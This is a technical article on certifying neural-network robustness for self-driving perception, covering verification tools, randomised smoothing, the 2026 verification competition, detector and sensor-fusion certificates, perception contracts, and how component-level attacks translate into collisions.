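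Even so, a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems, some of which contain counterexamples hidden from this kind of attack. A counterexample is a permitted input that violates the property being checked, such as a disturbance that changes the decision. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs projected gradient descent before attempting a proof, found no counterexamples, while the best tool found 45.

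### Lines, then branches

Interval arithmetic failed on the small classifier because it discarded the link between the two units. Linear bound propagation keeps such links by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If a unit's weighted sum *z* can lie anywhere from *l* (negative) to *u* (positive), its output *y* satisfies

α*z* ≤ *y* ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*) ÷ (*u* − *l*), for any α between 0 and 1

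The program works backwards from the margin, replacing each unit with whichever line makes the margin smaller. This leaves a linear function of the pixels, whose worst case follows from its weights, as for a linear classifier.

In the small example, *l* is −2ε and *u* is 2ε, so the upper lines are (x₁ − x₂)/2 + ε and (x₂ − x₁)/2 + ε. When the program adds them, the inputs cancel, leaving 2ε. The margin is therefore at least 0.3 − 2ε, and this method finds the true radius of 0.15 without splitting.

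The slope α of the lower line can be chosen, and the choice can greatly affect the certified radius. For example, the margin 0.1 + max(0, *z*) − 0.5*z*, with *z* = x₁ − x₂ and the input again at (0.5, 0.5), never falls below 0.1, so no disturbance changes the decision. With α = 0, the bound is 0.1 − 0.5*z*, which certifies a radius of only 0.1, and α = 1 gives the same radius. With α = 0.5, the two terms in *z* cancel, leaving a constant bound of 0.1 that proves robustness to disturbances of every size.

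A large network has thousands of such units, and the errors of all their lines add up. When the resulting bound is too weak, branch and bound refines it:

1. Bound the margin over all permitted disturbances. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete.
2. Otherwise, pick a ReLU that could be on or off and treat the two cases separately. Within each case, that unit is exactly linear.
3. Compute a new bound for each case. Drop the cases with a positive bound and split the rest again.
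4. Stop when no cases remain, when a counterexample turns up or when time runs out.

The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, combines these ideas. It adjusts the slopes α to get the best bound, includes each split as a constraint when computing bounds, and processes many cases at once on a graphics processor. For smaller networks it can also use the exact mixed-integer encoding. Given unlimited time, branch and bound on a ReLU network always reaches an answer, but the number of cases can double with every split.

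Each run tests only one disturbance size. To estimate a radius, an engineer repeats the run at different sizes, each time halving the gap between the largest size proved safe and the smallest known to cause a failure. Six conclusive runs reduce the gap to a sixty-fourth of its original width, but a single run that times out can halt the process.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the network's internal structure altogether. The engineer adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and lets the results vote. The class that wins most often is the decision of a new classifier, the smoothed classifier. If the top class has probability *p*_A under the noise, the runner-up has *p*_B, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the certified L2 radius is

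R = (σ ÷ 2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)]

Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.25, *p*_A = 0.99 and *p*_B = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(*p*_B) is −2.33, so the radius is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58.

The formula works because a disturbance of L2 size *r* only shifts the cloud of noisy images by *r*/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this shift lowers the top class's probability to Φ(2.33 − *r*/σ) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(−2.33 + *r*/σ). At *r* = 0.58, both reach 0.5, so the vote is tied.

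The method uses only the network's predictions, so it applies to networks of any size. The guarantee is statistical, however, because the engineer has to estimate a lower bound on *p*_A from a sample. If the network classifies all of 1,000 noisy copies as "pedestrian", this shows at 99.9 per cent confidence only that *p*_A is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of about 0.62. With 100,000 copies, all classified as "pedestrian", the radius is about 0.95. Up to one such certificate in a thousand may be wrong because of an unlucky sample, and a camera that takes 12 images a second records a thousand in 83 seconds.

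The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier. The original network may have a much smaller radius at the same image, so the car itself would have to run the vote. At 1,000 copies per image, one camera would require 12,000 network runs a second. A vote over fewer copies takes less computation but may pick the wrong class by chance.

A radius of 0.58 also covers only small disturbances. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from white to black changes its three colour values by 1 each, which has an L2 size of √3, or about 1.73, and so falls outside the certificate. A disturbance of 0.58 spread evenly over a 30 × 30 colour image of a road sign changes each value by almost three of its 255 brightness steps. Spread over a full nuScenes camera image, it changes each value by 0.07 of a step.

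### What verifiers achieved in 2026

The annual verification competition offers the best public evidence of what proof methods can do. In July 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, which the organisers ran on 3,618 problems in 30 groups, using cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The limits within a group were meant to total at most six hours. Tools gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for an incorrect one, with no bonus for finishing early.

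Alpha-beta-CROWN won, as it had in 2025, deciding 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The table gives alpha-beta-CROWN's results on the problem groups most relevant to perception, and on an older aircraft problem for comparison.

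| Group | Input values | Problems | Proved | Broken | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Indoor objects, camera moved (MetaRoom) | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | about 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
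| Reduced YOLO detector | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| CCTSDB-YOLO detector | 2 | 39 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Distance to the car ahead (cGAN) | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Katz and colleagues studied these aircraft networks in 2017. Some of their proofs took days and others never finished. Three tools have now settled all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question. Four tools also solved all 100 logic puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, that one entrant had encoded as ReLU networks.

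VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, far more than the other image classifiers in the table, yet alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Fifteen took less than half a minute and three took about 18 minutes. Some of the properties let only a single pixel change, so difficulty depends on how much of the image the disturbance can alter, as well as on the number of parameters.

The traffic-sign results are the most discouraging for driving. The three networks recognise 43 kinds of German sign, and two of them classify more than 95 per cent of test images correctly. Their designers tested three images per network, each with L-infinity disturbances of size 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, and set a time limit of 480 seconds. No tool proved robustness in any of the 45 cases. Alpha-beta-CROWN found a disturbance that changed the network's answer in 36 cases, Vibecheck in 22 and PyRAT in one.

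Any disturbance allowed at size 3 is also allowed at size 5, so the nine undecided cases should mostly involve the smallest sizes. The run times are consistent with this. If the log lists each image's five sizes in order, a disturbance of at most 3 changed the decision on eight of the nine images, and one of at most 5 changed it on the ninth. The sizes are presumably brightness steps out of 255, and few people would notice changes this small.

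These are binarised networks, an unusual design that restricts most weights to +1 or −1 to save memory and power. Their units jump between two values, whereas a ReLU's output changes gradually. The nine images show that a network can be 96 per cent accurate and still have very small radii, but they are too few to show how sign recognition behaves in general.

Developers can train a network so that proofs succeed more often, but this lowers its accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University contributed six such classifiers to the competition. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one classifier trained to resist two brightness steps is correct on 83.5 per cent of test images, and the verifier proved robustness for 66.0 per cent. Another, trained for eight steps, is correct on 57.2 per cent, with robustness proved for 35.5 per cent. A wider version of the two-step network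 is slightly more accurate, at 85.4 per cent, but the verifier proved robustness for only 60.3 per cent. The verifier reached no answer within 1,000 seconds on 14 per cent of the images.

### Rounding errors and trust in a proof

When two tools disagree, the organisers take the counterexample from the tool that reports a violation and run the network on it. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the same input could produce slightly different outputs on different hardware, because computers round the results of arithmetic and perform the operations in different orders. A counterexample that changed the decision on one machine might therefore not change it on another.

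They therefore scored the main competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to 0.000001. The tolerance raised the number of answers marked incorrect from 62 to 495. Most of these came from SobolBox, which infers from samples that a property holds but does not prove it. Tools that attempt proofs also lost points.

For 2026, Ladner and colleagues removed the tolerance on inputs because it changes the property being verified. In the small classifier above, a verifier can prove that no disturbance up to 0.1499 changes the decision. If the referee allows inputs to exceed that limit by 0.0002, another tool can report the disturbance of 0.15 as a valid counterexample, so the two tools would give opposite answers and both be right.

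A counterexample must now lie exactly within the permitted inputs, but its output may still fall short of a violation by up to 0.0001 to allow for rounding. A counterexample that falls short in this way earns full points but can't be used to penalise a tool that claims a proof. The results seem to include at least one such case. Of 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 34 and found counterexamples to the other 16, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found counterexamples to 17. At least one problem must therefore have received opposite answers, yet no tool lost points.

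Verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic, but a vehicle's chip rounds its results, and may round more coarsely than the server that ran the proof. A certified radius should therefore include a small allowance for rounding, or the proof should cover the chip's arithmetic.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Under the competition rules, a claimed proof is accepted unless another tool produces a counterexample. On 200 problems with small vision transformers, a type of image network, the tool ACT claimed to have proved all 200, many of them in about a second, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123. The designers had already removed the problems for which they could find a counterexample, so a false claim would be hard to detect. ACT may have a better method, but the organisers marked ten of its answers in other problem groups as incorrect. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that others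 can check, which a safety assessor would also need.

### When a detector's decision changes

A classifier changes its decision when another class wins. A detector produces a list of boxes, so engineers have to say what counts as a changed decision before they can speak of a radius at all. Three definitions are common:

- *A lost object:* no box for the pedestrian has a confidence above the detector's threshold.
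- *A wrong class:* the box is there, but its label is now "cyclist".
- *A misplaced box:* the intersection over union (IoU) of the predicted box and the true one falls below a limit, often 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together.

Each of the three definitions gives its own radius. If an engineer counts any of these as a failure, the smallest radius applies. None of the definitions covers false objects, which need a separate requirement that no new box appears.

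The IoU limit also allows smaller shifts, in pixels, for distant objects than for near ones. When a box of width *w* slides sideways by *s*, its IoU with the original position is (*w* − *s*) ÷ (*w* + *s*), which reaches 0.5 when *s* is a third of *w*. The box can therefore shift by 3 pixels for a distant pedestrian 9 pixels wide, and by 30 pixels for a nearby one 90 pixels wide, before the detection is lost.

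The competition's reduced YOLO problems use the first two definitions. YOLO detectors, which are widely used, divide the image into a grid and propose several boxes per cell. The alpha-beta-CROWN team replaced most of one version with a much smaller network, which takes images of 52 × 52 pixels and proposes five boxes for each cell of a 13 × 13 grid, or 845 in all. The property holds if, under every permitted disturbance, the network still detects the same object in at least one box with enough confidence.

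Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 66 of these 72 problems, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT 64 each, and PyRAT 50. No tool found a counterexample. The agreement between separate programs makes the proofs more credible, but the property is weak because the surviving box need not be the one the detector would originally have chosen, and there is no explicit minimum for how well it must fit the object. The developers had also trained the network to withstand attack.

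In the CCTSDB-YOLO group, four tools decided all 39 problems, proving 11 and finding counterexamples to 28. The disturbance has only two effective inputs, so a verifier can divide their range into small squares and check each one. Ladner and colleagues publish no description of this group, and an engineer can't relate the results to road conditions without knowing what the two inputs represent.

### Bounding the overlap of two boxes

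IoU is awkward to verify because it multiplies and divides coordinates, while most verifiers expect linear properties. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), at Airbus and the French research centre ONERA, address this in *Verification for Object Detection*. Their example is a detector that locates the runway for an aircraft on approach. They first use an ordinary verifier to find how far each edge of the predicted box can move under the disturbance, then calculate the lowest IoU of any box within those ranges.

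Suppose that the true box is a square from 0 to 10 in both directions, and that each edge of the predicted box can lie up to 1 unit from the true one. The predicted area is then between 8 × 8 = 64 and 12 × 12 = 144, and the shared area is between 64 and 100. Plain interval arithmetic combines the worst value of each quantity:

64 ÷ (100 + 144 − 64) = 0.36

This falls below the limit of 0.5, so the check fails. But one part of the calculation takes the box to be as small as possible and another takes it to be as large as possible, and no single box can be both.

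Cohen and colleagues avoid this by checking only the 16 boxes in which each of the four edges is at one end of its range. IoU always falls as an edge moves away from its true position, wherever the other edges are, so one of these boxes must have the lowest IoU. Here it is the smallest box, with an IoU of 64 ÷ 100 = 0.64, and the check succeeds.

The result is exact for the given ranges, but the network might never move all four edges inwards at once, so a failed check doesn't prove that the detector is unstable.

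The tests are much simpler than perception in a car. One network locates a handwritten digit on a black background of 90 × 90 pixels, and the other locates a runway in a 256 × 256 image. Each has only a few layers and outputs a single box. A full detector proposes many boxes, so a disturbance can also change which of them has the highest confidence.

Cohen and colleagues tested random noise and changes in brightness and contrast on 40 images per network. The noise was at most 0.002 per pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is half a brightness step, too little to register reliably in an ordinary image file. For the runway network, they changed brightness by up to 0.02, or about five steps. A brightness change affects all pixels together, so it has one degree of freedom, whereas noise can change each pixel separately.

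### Certificates for camera and lidar together

In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend randomised smoothing to detectors that combine a camera with a lidar. They describe it as the first method to certify such systems. The disturbance is a rotation of the car ahead or a change in its distance, and it alters the image and the lidar points together.

Turning a car slightly changes many pixels by a large amount, so the L2 size of the disturbance far exceeds any radius that ordinary smoothing could certify directly. Huang and colleagues therefore divide the range of angles into a fine grid and use smoothing only to cover the small gaps between neighbouring grid points.

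They also replace the vote with a median, since a detector outputs numbers. For each output, such as the confidence or the position of the box, the system runs on many noisy copies and takes the middle value. The noise has one strength for pixels, σ_x, and another for lidar points, σ_p. If M_x and M_p are the largest L2 distances from any permitted image or point cloud to its nearest grid point, then the median at every angle is at least as high as the lowest value, over all grid points, of the percentile

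Φ(−√[(M_x ÷ σ_x)² + (M_p ÷ σ_p)²])

For example, if the two ratios are 0.3 and 0.4, the square root is 0.5 and Φ(−0.5) is 0.31. The engineer measures the 31st percentile of the confidence at each grid angle. If the lowest of these is above 0.8, Huang and colleagues' usual threshold, the smoothed detector finds the car at every angle in the range. The same calculation with the 69th percentile gives an upper limit. The two limits give a range for each coordinate of the box, and these ranges give a lower limit on the IoU.

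Huang and colleagues used the CARLA driving simulator to compare two fused detectors, CLOCs and Focals Conv, with a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector. For rotation, they report a certified detection accuracy of up to 100 per cent and a certified IoU figure of 53.23 per cent, which they say are gains of 25.19 and 53.23 percentage points over single-sensor detectors. The second gain equals the IoU figure itself, which would mean that the single-sensor detector in that comparison had no certified result. But the abstract gives the largest gain as 48.39 per cent, so the exact advantage is unclear.

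The certificate also assumes that, between two neighbouring grid points, the image never differs more from the image at one grid point than the image at the other does. This was checked by experiment but not proved. The tests cover one vehicle ahead, in simulation, and don't include fog, a missing sensor or an attacker who manipulates the lidar separately. Focals Conv did badly in the fog tests by Dong and colleagues, so an advantage under rotation doesn't carry over to every disturbance.

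### Outputs that are numbers

For a network that estimates a quantity, such as the distance to the car ahead, engineers set an output tolerance τ and define the radius as the size of the smallest disturbance that moves the estimate by more than τ. Without this tolerance, the radius would be close to zero, because almost any disturbance changes the estimate slightly.

Suppose disturbances δ₁ and δ₂ to a linear network's inputs change its distance estimate by 4δ₁ − 2δ₂ metres. An L-infinity disturbance of size ε can then change the estimate by up to 6ε metres, so the radius is 0.25 for a tolerance τ of 1.5 metres and 0.5 for a tolerance of 3 metres. A radius for a distance network is therefore meaningful only if τ is given. The value of τ has to come from the planner, which determines how large an error the car can tolerate. The tolerance can differ for overestimates and underestimates, because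 overestimating the distance to an obstacle makes the car brake too late, while underestimating it makes the car brake too early.

The competition's cGAN problems apply this idea. One network generates an image of a car at a requested distance, and another estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs: the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. Each input can vary within a small range, and the estimate must stay within a slightly larger range centred on the same distance. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved that it does in 8 of the 21 problems and found counterexamples in 12.

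With this arrangement, the verifier searches only images that the first network can generate, which avoids images that look like static. However, a violation doesn't show which network is at fault, because the estimate may be wrong or the first network may have placed the car at the wrong distance. A proof applies to real streets only to the extent that the generated images resemble them, and those images are only 32 or 64 pixels wide.

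### The distance to production networks

Manufacturers don't publish the networks in their cars, so the most reliable size comparison uses the sensor data. The reduced YOLO detector receives 8,112 values per image, while one nuScenes camera delivers 4.32 million, about 530 times as many. In the 2026 competition, only the Collins Aerospace group came near that size, with 1.2 million inputs and 1.8 million parameters. Several tools found counterexamples to all six of its properties. A counterexample requires only one input that violates the property, so tools can still find them in networks too large for proofs to be feasible.

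The disturbances are also much smaller than those on the road. In the MetaRoom group, where alpha-beta-CROWN proved 93 of 100 cases, the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. The mildest miscalibration in MultiCorrupt is one degree, 4,000 times that rotation. The disturbances are this small partly because the problem converts the camera's movement into a separate range for each pixel, so the verifier must also check combinations of pixel values that no camera movement could produce.

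Computing time limits how many images engineers can verify. Many proofs for the TinyImageNet classifier took around 30 seconds. A camera recording 12 images a second produces 43,200 in an hour, and verifying them all at 30 seconds each would take 15 days. That estimate covers only one size of disturbance and a network far smaller than those used in driving. Engineers can therefore verify a sample of recorded images before release, but not each image as the car drives.

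Randomised smoothing is the only one of these methods whose computing requirements don't depend on the network's internal structure, and Huang and colleagues have applied it to full-sized research detectors. Proofs look most promising for disturbances with few degrees of freedom. A change in brightness, a turn of the camera or the angle of the car ahead can each be described with one number, and the competition's tools do best when only a few numbers vary. Unlike a small L2 norm over millions of pixels, such disturbances also correspond to something an engineer can measure on a vehicle.

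## When a perception error becomes a collision

A detector may miss a pedestrian in one camera image and find her in the next without affecting how the car drives, but in other circumstances a similar error can kill her. The outcome depends on how far away she is, how fast the car is moving, how long the error lasts, and what the tracker and planner do in the meantime.

### Room to stop

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a pedestrian standing in its lane. The brakes act half a second after the car first detects the pedestrian, then slow it at 6 m/s².

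stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 20 × 0.5 + 400 ÷ 12 = 43.3 m

If the detector can find her from 80 metres, the car has 36.7 metres to spare, which it covers in 1.8 seconds. At 10 images a second, the detector could miss her in 18 images in a row and the car would still stop in time.

Now suppose that fog delays detection until she is 40 metres away. The car travels 10 metres before the brakes act, has 30 metres left, and hits her at √(400 − 2 × 6 × 30) = 6.3 m/s, or about 23 km/h. It needed another 3.3 metres to stop. Impact speed rises with the square root of the shortfall, so the first few missing metres add the most speed. A shortfall of one metre results in an impact at 3.5 m/s.

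Based on these numbers, the robustness radius could have a counterpart for the whole vehicle, defined as the smallest loss of detection range, or the shortest run of missed images, that turns a stop into a crash. In this example, it is 36.7 metres or 19 images. The same detector gives very different results at other speeds.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Range to spare from 80 m | Shortest run of missed images that causes a crash |
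|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 13.3 m | 66.7 m | 67 |
| 20 m/s | 43.3 m | 36.7 m | 19 |
| 25 m/s | 64.6 m | 15.4 m | 7 |
| 30 m/s | 90.0 m | None | 0 |

If the car is initially travelling at 30 m/s, it hits her at 11 m/s even with perfect detection from 80 metres. On a wet road that allows braking at only 4 m/s², the car needs 60 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and the rain may also shorten the camera's range.

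*Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022) turns a similar calculation into a check that can run while the car drives. For each nearby road user, its model finds the longest processing time per image that still lets the car avoid a collision. The model allows five images to confirm an object, assumes braking at 4.9 m/s² and uses only nine-tenths of the available distance. For a stationary obstacle and a car at 20 m/s that currently processes 30 images a second, these settings require about 3.5 images a second at 80 metres and 16 at 50 metres. In nine simulated scenarios with NVIDIA's driving software, processing at most 36 per cent of the usual 30 images a second was enough to avoid a collision. The model accounts for delays in detection but not for incorrect detections.

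### Missed images and tracks

The planner usually acts on tracks rather than single detections. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu et al., 2019) describes the two thresholds that most trackers use. A tracker creates a track once an object has appeared in H images in a row, and deletes it after R images without a match. At 30 images a second, a common recommendation is H = 6 (0.2 seconds) and R = 60 (2 seconds).

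At 20 m/s, the car travels 4 metres while the tracker confirms a pedestrian. After that, she stays on the planner's list even if the detector loses her for almost two seconds, although her estimated position becomes less reliable. To erase her track, an attacker therefore needs to cause 60 misses in a row. An attack with an independent 98 per cent chance of success on each image achieves 60 consecutive misses in only 30 per cent of attempts.

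Misplacing an object can be more dangerous than missing it. Jia and colleagues shifted the detected box instead of only erasing it, which gave the track a false velocity. In tests on 20 video clips, altering three consecutive images this way nearly always detached the track from the real object, while erasing the box in three images succeeded at most 25 per cent of the time. The false track could then drift into the car's lane for up to two seconds, and the real object went untracked for 0.2 seconds until the tracker confirmed it again. The 0.2-second gap matters only if the car has almost no distance to spare, but a false vehicle in the lane may trigger hard braking whenever it appears close enough for the planner to react. The tests used recorded video, so no car responded to the errors.

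*How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) treats each image as an independent trial in which the chance of detection is the detector's recall, the share of real objects it finds. Long runs of misses are then extremely rare. Even with a recall of 0.5, the chance of 19 misses in a row is about one in 524,000. But consecutive images show almost the same scene, so the detector can miss a pedestrian in a dark coat against a dark hedge in every image. If this happens with one pedestrian in a thousand, the chance of 19 misses in a row is at least one in a thousand, even if average recall is high.

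### Scoring detections by their effect on the plan

Average precision takes no account of where a missed pedestrian is standing. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) proposes running a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measuring how far the two plans differ. The planner outputs a probability for each future position of the car, up to four seconds ahead according to *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024). The score, called Planning KL-Divergence (PKL), adds up the following difference over those future moments, where *p* is a position's probability given the true objects and *q* its probability given the detected ones:

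difference = sum of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*) over all positions

Suppose there are only two options, "stop" and "continue", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 given the true objects. A perfect detector leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the difference is 0. If the detector misses a pedestrian in the lane and the probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9, the difference is 1.76. If it misses a parked car across the road and they become 0.88 and 0.12, the difference is 0.002.

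PKL measures how much the plan changed but not whether the change was dangerous. In the same example, if the road is clear and a false object makes the planner stop, the probabilities change from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 0.1, and the difference is again 1.76. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) points out that the score also depends on a trained planner and that its size is hard to interpret. It proposes measuring errors in the distance between the car and each object instead, which requires no planner.

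*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) applied PKL to every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. PKL correlated only somewhat with mAP and responded differently to speed, traffic density and intersections. These differences do not show that PKL predicts driving performance better than mAP does. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) compared several scores with results from simulated driving. The average error in the planned path correlated at 0.78 with the driving score and 0.77 with the number of collisions, but scores based on mAP correlated more strongly. All of these tests used a single planner, and another planner might depend on different objects.

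The usual accuracy score for lane detection can be misleading. It counts a detected point as correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the true line, and it gives equal weight to near and distant points and to the car's own lane and neighbouring lanes. Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, let lane detectors steer a simulated car. In their attack examples, the detector SCNN always had a higher accuracy score than PolyLaneNet but made it much harder to keep the car centred.

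Sato and Chen also report correlations of −0.55 or lower between the usual scores and the car's largest deviation from the lane centre, and conclude that better scores may have made driving worse. Taken literally, a negative correlation would mean that higher scores went with smaller deviations, so the conclusion holds only if they reversed the sign of one of the scores. The direct comparison of the two detectors is easier to interpret. The metric they propose to replace the usual scores uses the detected lane for one step, lets the car follow the true lane centre afterwards, and records the largest deviation. It needs little enough computation to be used during training, but its correlation with the full simulation was as low as 0.38 in some tests.

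### Searching for the likeliest crash

Testers can observe whether a perception error grows or disappears in a closed-loop simulation, because the car acts on the detector's output and its movement determines the next image. They can't observe this in a recording, where the next image is the same whatever the detector outputs.

Random tests seldom find a crash. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that 5,000 random fault injections over several weeks produced no safety hazard. A search guided by a statistical model of the driving system found 561 critical faults in under four hours, and 460 of them led to hazards, in 68 scenes. Unlike the search results, the random tests can be used to estimate how often faults are hazardous. If the randomly injected faults represent those that occur in use, fewer than about 0.06 per cent of faults are hazardous, with 95 per cent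 confidence.

Adaptive stress testing brings probability into the search. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the task as follows:

maximise the probability of a sequence of states and disturbances that ends in failure

A learning program chooses a disturbance at each step, such as an error in a measured position, and gets a higher score for reaching a crash through more likely steps. The result is closely related to the robustness radius because, if the errors are independent and Gaussian with equal variance, the most likely sequence that causes a crash also has the smallest L2 norm over the whole run.

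*How Do We Fail?* (2022) applied adaptive stress testing to lidar perception by removing points, and found failures that were more probable than those found by random search. A competing method that removed points from particular vehicles found failures sooner, but used disturbances that are improbable on a road. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, note that the search tends to return crashes the car could not have avoided and to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. They found a more varied set of failures by building knowledge about driving into the search.

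Testers can also skip the sensors and corrupt the list of detected objects directly. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) compared 9,661 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights, all with such errors injected, with 8,695 undisturbed crossings. Missed objects, blind regions, false objects, delays and errors that drifted in angle all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Errors that drifted in a straight line made the car pass closer to other vehicles but didn't significantly increase collisions, so counting only crashes would have missed their effect. The method works with any combination of sensors and networks, but it doesn't show how often real sensors would produce each error.

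### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies how much perception error the controller can tolerate and still keep the car safe. In the earlier example, the car travelling at 20 m/s might have a controller that brakes fully as soon as the reported distance to the pedestrian is 50 metres or less.

1. The car must begin to respond while she is at least 43.3 metres away.
2. At 10 images a second, the car moves 2 metres between readings, so the response may come up to 2 metres late.
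3. Perception may therefore overestimate her distance by at most 50 − 2 − 43.3 = 4.7 metres.
4. Engineers compare the detector's readings with true distances in the intended conditions to check that it stays within this limit. A missed pedestrian also breaks the contract, because the controller then receives no distance to brake for.

An engineer needs an output tolerance τ to compute a robustness radius for a distance network, and here τ is 4.7 metres. A contract may also limit underestimates.

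Miao, Darir and Mitra, in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a contract formally as a map M. For each true state *x* of the car and its surroundings, M(*x*) is the set of permitted observations. The definition also uses an invariant set, a set of safe states from which the controller can always keep the car within the set. A contract has to meet two conditions:

- *Conformance:* in every state in the invariant set and every environment covered, the perception module's observation lies in M(*x*).
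- *Correctness:* in every state in the invariant set, the controller's response to any observation in M(*x*) keeps the car in the set.

Earlier work used such contracts to analyse lane keeping and, in *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), automated landing. Engineers can prove correctness from the car's dynamics, as in the arithmetic above, but conformance usually rests on test data. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) did derive a mathematical bound on perception errors, but only close to the training data and under assumptions about smoothness.

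While driving, a car has only its observation, not the true state *x*, so it can't look up M(*x*). Miao and colleagues therefore reverse the map and collect every true state that could have produced the observation. If the contract above allows underestimates of up to 10 metres, a reading of 55 metres means the pedestrian is between 50.3 and 65 metres away. The correction passes the riskiest of these states, 50.3 metres, to the controller.

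If perception conforms to the contract, the true state is among the candidates, so the chosen state is at least as risky as the true one. The safety proof also requires that any action that is safe in a riskier state is safe in a less risky one. This condition is reasonable for the distance to a car ahead, but doubtful for lane keeping, where the paper's example measures risk as distance from the lane centre. A car near the left edge and one near the right edge are then about equally at risk but need to steer in opposite directions.

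Miao and colleagues tested the method in the CARLA simulator on a car that follows another vehicle and keeps its lane. Three road shapes, six weather settings and three steering controllers gave 54 scenarios. The car completed all of them safely when given true positions, but only the nine in clear weather when it used positions from its neural networks. In the other 45, it crashed or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe. The corrected runs took on average 2.8 per cent longer than runs with true positions, so the improvement did not come just from driving much more slowly.

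The 12 remaining failures occurred because perception did not conform to the contract. A neural network had learned from 5,000 examples to predict the set of possible states, and on new data that set contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. The theorem does not apply to the other 8.8 per cent. In the same weather and with the same perception networks, the correction recovered 6 of 15 scenarios with one steering controller, 12 with another and all 15 with the third. Miao and colleagues deliberately chose extreme weather, so the 45 failures in 54 scenarios are not an estimate of the failure rate on real roads. The distances also relied on a simulated depth camera, which may be more accurate than a real sensor in fog.

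### The same attack at component and system level

Before the tests on production cars, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested stop-sign attacks in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They printed altered signs, filmed them from 45 down to 4 metres away, and recorded how often each detector missed them. They then entered these miss rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner and a controller, and made ten runs at each of three speeds.

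The five attacks had average success rates between 5.2 and 71.2 per cent at component level, but none made the simulated car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The detection rates for the most successful attack, RP2 against the detector YOLO v2, explain much of this difference.

| Distance to sign | Unaltered sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
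| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–45 m | 0% | 0.1% or less |

The 71.2 per cent is the average miss rate over nine distance bands, five of which lie beyond 20 metres, where the detector never found the unaltered sign either. The average for the unaltered sign is 66.4 per cent, so the attack added only about five percentage points. Another attack lowered YOLO v3's detection rate at long range, but the network still found the sign 90.4 per cent of the time between 15 and 20 metres. The car needs about 15 metres to brake from 30 mph, and the tracker had registered the sign by the time the car was that close.

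Wang and colleagues next redesigned the attacks for the critical range, the distances at which the car has to decide whether to stop. For RP2 at 25 mph, one change raised the average miss rate over all distances only from 71.2 to 74.2 per cent, but it raised the miss rate within the critical range from 33.1 to 54.7 per cent. The share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line rose from 0 to 90 per cent. An average over all distances can therefore hide the misses that determine whether the car stops.

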